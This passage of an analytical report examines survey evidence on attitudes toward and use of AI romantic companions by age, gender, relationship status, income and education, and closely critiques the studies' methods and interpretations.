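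Both groups remained skeptical. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 3.3 for Jackie's potential to inspire people or make them better, and 2.6 for its potential as a caring presence they felt in step with. Describing Jackie as having a mind raised the rating for closeness somewhat, but not the rating for self-improvement. People who already thought that AI could feel saw more potential for closeness, and those who thought that it could plan and reason saw more potential for self-improvement.

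So disbelief in the machine's feelings seems to be part of the explanation. But a few sentences of description are a weak way to change what someone believes about minds, and the average rating for Jackie's capacity to feel was only 2.3. The experiment measured whether people thought Jackie would make a good companion, not whether they thought having an AI companion was wrong.

### Judging the person

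Disapproving of a relationship is different from thinking less of the person in it. People with AI partners expect others to look down on them, and one participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone". An experiment could test whether they are right by describing two people who differ only in that one has an AI partner, and asking strangers what they think of each. The closest experiments so far concern people who use AI in their relationships with other humans.

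Psychologists at the University of Kent found that people thought someone who used AI to write a personal message was less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the writing was good (University of Kent, *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*). People still thought less of senders who were honest about using AI, who had good reasons for it, or who finished the task themselves (University of Kent, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*). They were far less critical of using AI to write code or organize a schedule. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explained that people see using AI for social tasks as a sign of caring less about what those tasks represent.

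This finding may not carry over to AI partners. The recipient of a love letter hopes the writer put some effort into it, but a single man who talks to Replika in the evenings isn't neglecting anyone. People might find him sad or odd, but they have less reason to call him uncaring. The finding applies better to someone like Ayrin, whose husband could have felt that Leo was getting attention that should have gone to him.

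In a Kinsey Institute survey of singles, 61% said sexting with a chatbot "crosses a line", but only 32% called it cheating, the Dallas Observer reported. VICE's *people are cheating on their partners with ai* reports that 29% said the same of forming a romantic connection with an AI, and that 72% objected to sexting with another human. Since 32% is less than half of 72%, the gap is wider than the article suggests when it concludes that bots are "just a step behind actual people". Most of these singles seem to consider a partner's AI lover a lesser offense than a human one, and many seem to consider it an offense other than infidelity.

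Part of the disapproval of AI romance may come from a broader stigma against using AI. *Understanding AI Stigma* (Goh, Yap and Hartanto, 2026) presents a 12-item scale of how far people look down on AI users in general, developed with 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. Those who scored high also tended to be afraid of technology and anxious about AI. Some of the people who disapprove of someone having an AI boyfriend may therefore also think less of a colleague for using ChatGPT at work. An experiment would need to compare AI partners with some other use of AI to separate objections to the romance from this general stigma.

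### Whether familiarity will bring acceptance

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI considered its uses more acceptable. The correlation was 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. People with more experience of a particular use usually saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. These perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. The researchers suggest that norms could change as more people encounter a use of AI, because it comes to seem less unnatural and acceptance rises.

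That could happen with AI romance, but the correlation can't show it. The people who try an AI partner are mostly those who saw little wrong with it beforehand, so acceptance may lead to experience rather than the reverse. A third factor, such as youth or a taste for novelty, may also lead to both. The 44% doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because the researchers measured experience, perceptions and acceptance at the same time. Participants also had very little experience of AI romance, with average scores of 1.14 for text and 1.05 for robots, close to the bottom of a five-point scale.

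Experiments avoid the problem that people normally choose for themselves whether to try AI companions. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, after a month of use, people saw AI designed to seek a relationship as relatively more like a friend and less like a tool. Exposure can therefore change how people think of a chatbot. But someone may come to see a chatbot as a friend and still think it wrong to marry one, and people who only hear about a neighbor's AI girlfriend don't get that exposure.

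A first encounter with companion-like AI may even put people off slightly. In the four-country experiment in *CompanionSim* (2026), companion-like behavior made people like and trust an AI a little less, and the drop tended to be larger among those who used AI less often. This could be because familiarity softens the reaction or because people who dislike this behavior avoid AI.

Online dating is a useful precedent because it was also once a strange way to find love. *Exploring Prejudice Toward Tinder* (Sciara, Contu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stigma toward dating app users as still significant, although the apps are now widespread. And dating apps had an advantage that AI partners lack, since couples who met through them look like any other couple.

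## Differences by age

Older people are much less willing than younger people to have an AI partner, and less likely to use AI for company. But on most measures, adults in their twenties are about as accepting as people in their thirties and early forties, and on some they are more hostile.

In June 2026, Dawn reported forecasts about AI and happiness from a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in six economies. In the survey, 48% of people aged 18 to 24 and 47% of those aged 25 to 34 expected "AI intimacy companions" to improve happiness through emotional support. The share then fell with age, to about a quarter of people aged 55 and over. When asked about deeper connection and sexual wellbeing instead, 32% of the youngest group were hopeful, compared with 38% of those aged 25 to 34.

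Star X Gen, a media company in Tokyo, commissioned the survey, which counted everything from chatbots to sex dolls as "companions". If a 20-year-old pictures ChatGPT and a 60-year-old pictures a doll, their answers will differ even if they would agree about either product. Only 17% of all respondents said they would consider using a doll.

Pooling the six economies may also have widened the gap. Indonesians were far more hopeful than Europeans, and Indonesia's population is much younger than Germany's or Japan's. If each national sample matched its population, Indonesians made up a larger share of the pooled under-25s than of the pooled over-55s, and part of the age gap reflects differences between countries. Those differences can't explain all of it, because younger adults were more open to using a doll in every economy. In Japan and Germany, the share of younger adults open to using one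 was nearly double the national average.

### The drop comes in middle age

American surveys that use similar age bands show where the change happens.

| Measure | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots at all (Gottfried and colleagues) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Have used AI for any of seven companion purposes (Rainie and Husser, internet users only) | 36% | 38% | 17% | 14% |
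| Have had an AI romance, or "definitely" or "probably" could (YouGov, middle bands 30–44 and 45–64) | 11% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Could "definitely not" have one (YouGov, same bands) | 65% | 68% | 83% | 93% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society (Gottfried and colleagues) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

In the figures from Rainie and Husser and from YouGov, the two younger groups are within three points of each other, and the drop comes somewhere between 45 and 50. YouGov's question about a "deep emotional bond" with a chatbot showed the same pattern: 49% of each younger group said "definitely not", compared with 62% of people aged 45 to 64 and 75% of those 65 and over. YouGov interviewed only about 200 to 300 people in each age group, so a gap of two or three points is not meaningful, but one of 15 or more is unlikely to be chance.

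Much of the drop in use is probably because fewer older people use chatbots at all. Dividing Rainie and Husser's figures by those from Gottfried and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the share of chatbot users in each age group who count as companion users. From youngest to oldest, the estimates are 55%, 62%, 40% and 61%. The two surveys drew on different samples, and Rainie and Husser left out people who aren't online, so each estimate could be off by a good many points. Still, they show no steady decline with age. Older people who use chatbots seem about as likely as young ones to use them for at least one of the seven purposes, which include amusement and personal advice.

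Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five adults under 30 had turned to a chatbot for emotional support, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and a smaller share of those over 50. General use can't explain the gap between the two younger groups, because they use chatbots at nearly the same rate. Among chatbot users, about 30% of those under 30 had turned to one for emotional support, compared with about 16% of those aged 30 to 49.

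Young adults are also more likely to use AI for companionship. In AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), 16% of all adults reported doing so, and the share was higher among under-30s. Cheddar put it at about a quarter. AP-NORC interviewed more young people than their share of the population, but with 386 of them the margin of error was still 6.6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 32%. The loose wording of AP-NORC's question probably raised the figure at every age. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, young men and women were each about twice as likely as older adults of the same sex to have chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner.

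### Young adults who object

Young adults use chatbots the most, but they are the age group most pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 14% of those under 30 expected AI to be good for society, while 48% expected it to be bad. In YouGov's April poll, under-30s were more open to an AI romance than people over 45 were, but 64% of under-30s called it unacceptable for filmmakers to make trailers with AI, compared with 31% of people aged 65 and over.

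Wang and Toscano (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, found more resistance to AI romance among single Gen Z adults than among single Millennials. YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for them in May and June 2024, half of them Gen Z (aged 18 to 27) and half Millennials (28 to 39). It asked those who were neither married nor living with a partner how they felt about having an AI as a romantic partner. In this group, 74% of Gen Z and 67% of Millennials were against it or uncomfortable with it. Similar shares were open to it (7% of Gen Z and 8% of Millennials), so the difference was mostly in how many had mixed feelings or no firm view, at about 19% and 25%.

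This is weaker evidence than it seems that younger people are stricter. Being single at 21 is normal, but by 35 many of the people who wanted a partner have found one, and those still single may have more reason to consider an alternative. Wang and Toscano asked the whole sample, including married people, a similar question about AI friendship and found no significant difference by age. They also found none in whether people thought AI could replace real-life romance. The 74% also mixes moral objections with discomfort, because it includes people who answered "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships", and someone could choose that answer without objecting to a friend having an AI boyfriend.

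British results point the same way, and they suggest that familiarity does not necessarily lead to acceptance. In YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, 26% of people aged 18 to 34 were familiar with AI companions, compared with 8% of those aged 55 and over. But only about 14% of each age group would be comfortable forming a long-term connection with one, and 60% of the younger group would be "very uncomfortable", compared with 55% of all respondents. Half of the younger group worried about emotional dependence, compared with 23% of those aged 55 and over.

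People who were familiar with AI companions were much more likely to be comfortable with them, at 35%. If that figure held at every age, familiar people would account for about 9 of the 14 percentage points of comfort among the young, but only 3 of the 14 among the over-55s. Among people who knew little about AI companions, about 7% of the young and 12% of the over-55s would then be comfortable with them. So young Britons may be more wary than older ones who know equally little about the products, but this may not show in the overall figures because more young people are familiar with them.

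Talker Research (2026) polled 2,000 Americans online in July and found that 27% of Gen Z had flirted with a chatbot, compared with 16% of Millennials, 9% of Gen X and 2% of baby boomers. Oddly, Gen Z was also more likely than adults overall to call it cheating (36% compared with 24%).

These need not be the same people. Since 27% and 36% add up to only 63%, there may be nobody in Gen Z who both flirted with a chatbot and thought it was cheating. The two views are also compatible, because someone who thinks people can really fall for a chatbot has a reason to call flirting with it infidelity, while someone who thinks of it as a toy does not. A high figure for cheating may therefore mean that young people take AI romance more seriously, which would not show whether they approve of a single person having an AI partner. Another possible explanation is that more of the young respondents answered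 carelessly, which would raise both figures.

### What teenagers do and think

The best figures on American teenagers come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in fall 2025. Almost two-thirds used chatbots, mostly to look things up or get help with schoolwork. Sixteen percent had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew found a higher rate of use for emotional support or advice, 20%, among adults under 30 a few months later. The true figure for teenagers could be higher than 12%, because the survey firm Ipsos recruited them through their parents and some may have answered with a parent nearby.

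A much larger and better-known figure comes from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers for Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants nobody under 18 to use AI companions. The survey found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called this "mainstream teen behavior".

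The 72% includes much more than companionship. Robb and Mann first showed the teenagers a definition of AI companions as "like digital friends or characters", with examples such as chatting about "anything on your mind" and role-playing with characters from games or books. Homework help did not count, but ChatGPT did if someone used it as a companion. They then asked how often the teenagers interacted with AI companions, so a teenager who had joked once with a cartoon character on Character.AI could count as having used one.

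When Robb and Mann asked the teenagers what they used AI companions for, only a third chose at least one social purpose. The most common was practicing conversation (18%), followed by emotional support and role-play (12% each), friendship (9%), and romance or flirting (8%). Pew also found 12% for emotional support, so the two surveys agree where they measure the same behavior.

Few of these teenagers were giving up their friends. Of those who had used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% did the reverse. Two-thirds of all the teenagers found talking to AI companions less satisfying than talking to friends, while 10% found it more satisfying. Half did not trust the advice they got. Those aged 13 and 14 were more likely to trust it (27%) than those aged 15 to 17 (20%). But a third of users, or nearly a quarter of all American teenagers, had taken something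 important or serious to an AI instead of a person.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a larger survey, in which Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and in most countries these users were more likely to rate the experience medium than high or low. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a companion were lonelier on average, but the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else had caused both.

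Teenagers are also far more optimistic about AI than people a few years older. McClain and colleagues found that 36% of teenagers expected it to be good for them personally and 15% expected it to be bad. Among adults under 30, Gottfried and colleagues found 20% and 37%, respectively. This large difference between neighboring age groups is another reason not to assume that trends from older to younger adults continue among teenagers. These are opinions about AI in general, though, and a teenager who expects it to help with a career may still find an AI girlfriend ridiculous.

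### Age, cohort and period

A gap between young and old in a survey can have different causes. An age effect is a change that comes with getting older. People in their twenties might try AI romance because they are single and experimenting, then lose interest once they settle down. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. Wilson, a young woman whom Cheddar quoted, had no interest in an AI companion but sympathized with people her age who did, because of what the pandemic had done to their social lives. If she is right and the effect lasts, her generation will still be more open to AI companions at 60. A period effect is a change that affects people of all ages at around the same time, such as the arrival of ChatGPT or news of a teenager's death.

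One survey can't separate these. Suppose, for simplicity, that the share of people who reject AI romance follows straight lines:

rejection = *a* × age + *b* × birth year + *c* × survey year.

Within a single survey, each additional year of age means a birth year one earlier, so the slope from young to old is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the effect of being a year older and *b* is the effect of being born a year later. In YouGov's April poll, "definitely not" rose from 65% of under-30s to 93% of people 65 and over, or roughly 0.6 points per year of age. That fits a pure age effect (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0) and a pure cohort effect (*a* = 0, *b* = −0.6) equally well. It also fits *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, in which case people born later are more hostile at any given age and look more accepting in 2026 only because they are still young.

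If opposition depends only on age, today's 25-year-olds will be as opposed at 70 as today's 70-year-olds are, and the national figure of 78% will hardly move unless the population's age mix changes. If it depends only on when people were born, their opposition will stay at 65%, and the national figure will fall toward that as older people die. YouGov's report on the six economies took the second view, saying that "the next generation is actively redefining the boundaries of companionship", but it was based on only one round of answers. Generational labels encourage the same mistake. The World Happiness Report (2026) counts people born in or after 1997 as Gen Z, so in a single survey of adults from 2026, "Gen Z" just means people under 30.

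Asking the same questions over many years would help, because researchers could follow people born around 2000 as they aged. But repeated surveys alone could not separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year. Survey year equals age plus birth year, give or take a birthday, so adding the same number to the per-year effects of age and birth year and subtracting it from the effect of survey year leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers need an assumption from outside the data, for example that nothing happened between two surveys to change everyone's mind.

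That problem is smaller over short periods, because people barely age and little of the population is replaced by a new generation. Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use had risen at all ages since 2024, and that people in their thirties and forties had caught up with those under 30. Pew changed its question in the meantime, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but the gap closed in under two years, too quickly for aging or generational replacement to explain. Pollsters have no comparable series on whether people of different ages approve of AI romance.

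## Differences by gender and relationship status

In most surveys, men are slightly more open to AI intimacy than women, yet most of the people researchers study in online communities and interviews are women. Psychiatric Times (2026) cites a 2025 Brigham Young University study in which 31% of young men and 23% of young women had talked with an AI romantic partner, and reports that women made up roughly 89% of communities such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Taken at face value, these figures mean that among people who have tried AI romance, women are about 11 times as likely as men to join such a community.

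Interview samples also skew female. In *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), described earlier, 11 of the 13 interviewees and 79% of the 43 survey respondents were women. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, found mainly on the Chinese social media platform rednote. Only four were male or non-binary.

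### How large the gaps are

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to an AI friend, adults under 40 (Wang and Toscano) | 13% | 9% | 4 | ±3.3 |
| Have had a flirty or romantic chat with AI (Talker Research) | 15% | 8% | 7 | ±3.3 |
| Have used AI for any of seven companion purposes, internet users (Rainie and Husser) | 30% | 24% | 6 | ±3.3 |
| Use chatbots for companionship (Pew) | 4% | 4% | 0 | ±1.3 |
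| Use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew) | 8% | 11% | −3 | ±1.9 |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), which draws on the same survey as Gottfried and colleagues. The margins are estimates from the standard formula for a difference between two groups,

margin = 1.96 × √[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₁ + *w*(1 − *w*)/*n*₂],

where *m* and *w* are the shares of men and women, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers interviewed. They assume equal numbers of each sex and include an extra fifth to allow for weighting. Every gap except the one for companionship exceeds its margin, though the gap for AI friendship only just does. The first three surveys used online volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

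Much of the six-point gap in companion use comes from entertainment. Among the 30% of men and 24% of women online who were companion users, Rainie and Husser found that 73% of the men and 58% of the women had used AI for entertainment, which was enough to count as companion use. Multiplying these figures gives 22% of all men online and 14% of all women online. By the same calculation, men are also ahead on role-play (6% and 3%) and romantic chat (3.3% and 1.4%), but men and women are about equally likely to discuss feelings (8% and 9%) or seek personal advice (about 10% each).

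General attitudes to AI may explain part of the gap in openness, since a woman who is wary of AI in general will probably be wary of an AI friend too, whatever she thinks about friendship. In the Pew Research Center survey, 29% of men and 17% of women expected AI to be good for them personally. Wang and Toscano found that 20% of young men and 11% of young women were excited about AI's effect on society.

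### Why women are prominent in the communities

One possible explanation is that men and women use different products. ChatGPT is used by 44% of both men and women, but men are more likely to use Character.AI (4% of men and 2% of women) and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company (11% of men and 4% of women). In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 93% of respondents had used ChatGPT for their relationship. Men who use an app to generate pictures of a girlfriend would have little reason to join a community that mostly discusses conversations with ChatGPT.

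Some evidence suggests that looks matter more to men. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed young adults who had human partners. Among those who often used romantic chatbots, 62% of men and 40% of women wished that their partner looked like their AI. The gap was about half as large for how the partner behaved or talked. But these figures don't measure who uses "girlfriend" apps. *How Do Men and Women Use AI Romantic Companions* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, states that men are still the main users of AI romantic companions, but gives no figure.

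Women may also have more reason to want the company of other users. In *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), an interview study of Chinese women using an AI boyfriend, participants linked its appeal to women's disadvantages in real relationships, and one did not want to "settle for a real-life guy". People can share that grievance with each other, but someone who uses a chatbot for arousal, as many pornography users do, may not want to discuss it with anyone. *Digital love* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported on a survey of users by the Swiss psychologist Désirée Popelka, who found that men and women had different expectations but a similar underlying need.

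The communities are also too small to show who has AI partners in general. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had just over 75,000 members when Lee and colleagues described it. If 1% of American adults have had an AI romance, as YouGov found, that is more than 2.5 million people, and the community would include about 3% of them even if every member were an American adult who had had one. A woman founded it and named it after boyfriends, so its members could easily be mostly women even if most people with AI partners are men.

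Recruitment for interviews adds to the imbalance. Pang and colleagues tried to find men and contacted more than 200 bloggers, but they accepted only people with at least ten posts or comments about their AI partner, which excluded anyone who kept quiet about it. About 70% of rednote's users are women, and the share of women in the sample was even higher. The researchers cite earlier findings that most people in China who have AI romances are women, so the imbalance there may be partly real. The lead researchers were women, and two of them had tried AI intimacy themselves. They told participants this, which helped many speak freely but may have done less to attract men. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had dated an AI, warns that the few who had posted publicly may differ from casual users.

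The table may overstate the gap between men and women. Women may under-report sexual chats with AI if they are more ashamed of them than men are, and young men may answer less carefully. None of these surveys can rule out either possibility.

Women are prominent in the communities, but *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which tested a questionnaire on emotional bonds with AI, found no difference between the sexes in total score, emotional investment or anxiety about separation. Men scored slightly higher on romantic intimacy, by 0.21 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 56% of the time.

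It remains unclear whether most people in lasting AI relationships are men or women. In YouGov's larger poll, about 55 people (1%) said they had had an AI romance. Even with a perfect random sample, the share of women among them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### AI romance alongside a human partner

Some people in committed relationships also use AI as a romantic partner. Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were seriously dating, engaged or married. In that survey, 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acted like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% said they had tried it at some point. The share who did so often was about 18% among men and 13% among women, and 17% among married people compared with 13% among those who were dating. By contrast, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, found that only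 about 5% of posts described an AI relationship alongside a human one.

Both sponsors have a stake in the subject. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University says its mission is to fortify "the core institutions of family, religion, and constitutional government", and the Institute for Family Studies wants to strengthen marriage. The researchers call AI romance "counterfeit" and caution against using the word "relationship" for it. One of them, Michael Toscano, campaigns for laws on children's use of technology. These views are a reason to check how the researchers got their counts, though they don't make the counts wrong.

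The respondents came from opt-in panels run by the survey company Qualtrics, with quotas for sex, region and race. The final sample was 59% female, compared with a quota of 52%, but rebalancing the sexes would leave the result at about 15%. Sexual orientation is a bigger concern. About 15% of respondents described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual and 17% as bisexual, a high total even for young Americans. If these respondents use romantic chatbots more than others do, the 15% result is too high for young couples in general, but the researchers published no rates by orientation.

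The survey screened for careless answers with attention checks and a search for people who always chose the highest or lowest option. Random clicking can't explain most of the result either, because with four possible answers, 60% of the sample would have to click at random to put 15% on any one of them. A more likely problem is that the panel attracted people unusually comfortable with AI. In this sample, 37% thought that using a romantic AI companion while married was acceptable, and less than a third disapproved. When Wang and Toscano asked single people under 40 about having an AI partner themselves, 71% were opposed or uncomfortable. The questions differ, but one would expect people to be stricter about married users.

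The word "often" also had no definition. The researchers assume it means at least once a month, and they compare their result with a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. The 15% is best read as evidence that having a human partner doesn't stop young adults from using romantic chatbots, not as a reliable estimate of how many do.

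### What partners are told

Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about their use, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said their partner was mostly aware. The other 45% or so were therefore fully open. Since regular users made up 15% of the sample, about 8% of the whole sample were hiding at least part of their use, and 4% to 5% were hiding all of it.

The press release, which Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* carried, added that almost 70% of users said it was important that their partner never learn the full extent of their use. In the study itself, that figure applies only to frequent users who were already hiding something. The share of all regular users would be nearer 38%.

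People gave mixed reasons for secrecy. Half of the regular users thought their partner would react well to finding out, and only 32% thought keeping such a thing secret was bad. But among those who had not told their partner everything, 52% expected disapproval and 34% expected disclosure to harm the relationship. Among frequent users, 42% said secrecy took little or no effort. The Institute for Family Studies article *Simulated Soulmates*, by three of the researchers, argues that most users hide their chats because they know their partner would be upset. That fits the people who expected disapproval, but it doesn't explain those who expected a good reaction and still kept quiet.

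Willoughby and colleagues also compared the relationships of the heaviest users, the 9% who often both chatted and role-played with AI, with everyone else's. After adjusting for age, sex, orientation, education and religious attendance, they estimated that heavy users had a 28% chance of reporting a highly stable relationship, compared with 42% for others. For good communication, the figures were 74% and 82%. Heavy users were therefore about a third less likely to report high stability and a tenth less likely to report good communication. The researchers describe the differences as drops of 46% and 40% in likelihood, but those figures are drops in the odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't).

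Heavy users were more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationship (57% versus 49%), because they were happier with its physical side. The researchers suggest that AI gives people a "fragile satisfaction" by letting them avoid hard conversations, but they didn't test this. They surveyed only one member of each couple, and only once, so they can't tell whether troubled relationships lead people to AI, AI causes the trouble, or something else causes both. They acknowledge the first two possibilities. The press release mentions an increased likelihood of breakup or divorce, although the researchers didn't follow the couples to see whether they separated.

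### Pornography use and openness

People who watch a lot of pornography are more open to AI companions. Wang and Toscano found that 21% of adults under 40 who watched it daily were open to an AI friend, compared with 8% of those who rarely or never did. Among single people, just over 10% of daily viewers were open to an AI partner, about twice the share among those who rarely watched. This comparison is shaky because it includes few daily viewers. Only about one in ten people under 40 watches pornography daily, and some of them are not single.

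These figures can't show that pornography makes people want AI partners. Men are more open to AI friendship, and if they also watch more pornography, some of the link may reflect gender differences. Time spent online could also explain some of it, since 16% of people who spent more than six hours a day online for leisure were open to an AI friend, compared with 9% of the rest. People who tell a pollster they watch pornography every day may also be more willing to admit interest in an AI girlfriend.

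Willoughby and colleagues found that regular users of romantic chatbots watched more pornography and masturbated more than others, but also reported slightly more sex with their human partners. The last finding suggests that AI and pornography are not mainly replacing sex between partners. A stronger interest in sex in general would fit all three findings.

### Lonely, disabled and LGBTQ people

Earlier studies cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* identify loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships as main reasons for starting an AI romance. The survey by Rainie and Husser suggests that these reasons better explain why people turn to AI for company than for romance. Among companion users, 29% of the least sociable had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable, but the shares who had used it for romantic chat were almost identical (10% and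 9%). Inexperience with human partners is not an obvious cause either. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, people who had been in a romantic relationship scored higher on romantic intimacy with AI than people who never had.

Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines*, a press release for the 2025 Brigham Young study, reports that women who used AI relationship technologies were more likely to be depressed or lonely than women who did not. Among non-users, 41% were at risk of depression and 39% reported loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether using the technologies led to depression and loneliness or the reverse.

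Evidence about LGBTQ and disabled people is much scarcer. The *Secret Soulmates* sample included nearly 800 gay, lesbian and bisexual people, enough for a useful comparison with heterosexual people, but the researchers have not published one. Rainie and Husser break their results down by sex, age, education, race, income, region, party and sociability, but not by sexual orientation or disability. The housebound woman who told Hill about her British-accented ChatGPT illustrates how illness can lead someone to an AI companion, but her case can't show whether disabled people are more likely than others to have one.

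## Differences by income, education, politics and religion

Single young Americans with low incomes are less likely than richer ones to rule out an AI partner, though most of them still rule one out. This finding comes from a single poll, which YouGov conducted for Wang and Toscano in 2024. Later surveys asked adults how they use AI, not what they think of AI partners, and found small differences in use by class. These differences are larger among teenagers.

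### The class gap in the 2024 survey

YouGov completed 2,384 interviews and kept 2,000 that matched the American population aged 18 to 39 in gender, age, race and education. Only single respondents answered the question about romance. Among them, more than 80% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more were against having an AI partner or uncomfortable with the idea, compared with 64% of those with incomes below $40,000. The figure was 76% for those with a college education or still in college, and 67% for everyone else.

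Wang and Toscano didn't publish the number of singles in each group. If there were 1,200 singles, including 150 with the highest incomes and 500 with the lowest, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the income gap and 6 for the education gap. The observed gaps were at least 16 and 9 points, so they are probably real.

Age complicates both comparisons. Gen Z singles were more opposed than Millennials, and people in their early twenties usually earn less than people in their thirties. This should have increased opposition in the low-income group, so the income gap may be even wider among people of the same age. The education gap may be overstated because the college group included current students, who are mostly Gen Z.

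These figures measure how many singles refused an AI partner, not how many wanted one. Only 7% of all the singles were open to one, while 22% had mixed feelings or weren't sure. Unless nearly everyone who was open had a low income, most of the gap in refusal between income groups must come from people who were undecided. Wang and Toscano write that young adults with less education and income are "more open" to AI romance, but "less decided against it" would fit their published figures better.

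The gap was also specific to romance. When Wang and Toscano asked the whole sample about having an AI friend, they found no significant difference by income or education. They also found none in whether people thought AI could replace real-life romance. *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*, an Institute for Family Studies opinion piece by Toscano and a colleague, contradicts the original report by stating that lower-income Americans "believe more strongly that AI relationships are coming."

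Young adults in lower-income families objected less to AI as a partner, even though they were more worried about AI in general. Among them, 60% saw AI as a concern or a threat to society, compared with 49% of those in higher-income families.

In a January follow-up, Wang (2026) suggested that the class divide in marriage "may be widening in the age of AI", but took the figures on AI partners from the same 2024 survey, and a single survey can't show change over time.

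### What richer and poorer adults do

Rainie and Husser offer a more recent check, but their broad definition of a companion user includes people who only used a chatbot for fun. By that definition, companion users made up 24% of adult internet users with a high school education or less, 31% of those with some college, 29% of those with a four-year degree and 25% of those with a postgraduate degree. The share did not rise or fall steadily with education, and it was about 27% both for people with a four-year degree and for those without one. In each of these two groups, 9% of companion users had used AI for romantic chat, which is roughly 2.4% of the group's internet users.

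This counts against the idea that AI romance is mainly a habit of less educated people, but it doesn't refute the 2024 result. Rainie and Husser surveyed adults of all ages, including married people, and someone can flirt with a chatbot once while rejecting the idea of having one as a boyfriend.

Rainie and Husser published results by income only for the companion users, not for everyone they screened. Some of those results appear below.

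| Companion users who… | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $99,999 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI because of loneliness in the past six months | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| Ever use AI when "feeling lonely or depressed" | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| Used AI to discuss feelings | 34% | 32% | 30% |
| Used AI for personal advice | 33% | 39% | 44% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| Ever use AI for sexual chat or role-play | 11% | 9% | 5% |
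| Would rather talk to AI than to friends or family | 14% | 9% | 9% |

The loneliness row suggests that poorer users rely on AI more for company, and the nine-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. But the gap nearly disappeared when Rainie and Husser asked about loneliness again later in the questionnaire, this time together with depression. They also asked whether people sometimes chatted with AI "just to feel less alone", and the middle-income group agreed most often (43%, compared with 38% of the poorest and 33% of the richest). Because these three questions cover nearly the same subject but show different patterns, it would be a mistake to rely on the one with the clearest income trend.

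Poorer users can rely on AI more for company without poorer people as a whole doing so, because fewer poorer people use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. If the same share of chatbot users counted as companion users at every income, the share of all adults who turned to AI out of loneliness would be proportional to 41% × 24% = 9.8% for the poorest and 66% × 15% = 9.9% for the richest, which is about the same. With the later question, where companion users' answers differed little by income, richer adults would be well ahead. This is only a rough check, because the income bands in the two surveys don't match exactly.

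### Teenagers in poorer homes

The evidence of a class difference in use is better for teenagers. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) breaks down Pew's 2025 survey of teenagers by household income.

| Household income | Use any chatbot | Use ChatGPT | Use Character.AI | Online almost constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 48% | 15% | 54% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 53% | 13% | 49% |
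| $75,000 or more | 66% | 62% | 7% | 35% |

In the two lower income bands combined, 14% of teenagers used Character.AI, twice the rate in richer homes. ChatGPT use was higher in richer homes, so the difference isn't just that some teenagers use more chatbots. Dividing the Character.AI column by the column for any chatbot shows that about 27% of chatbot users in the poorest homes used Character.AI, compared with 11% in the richest group.

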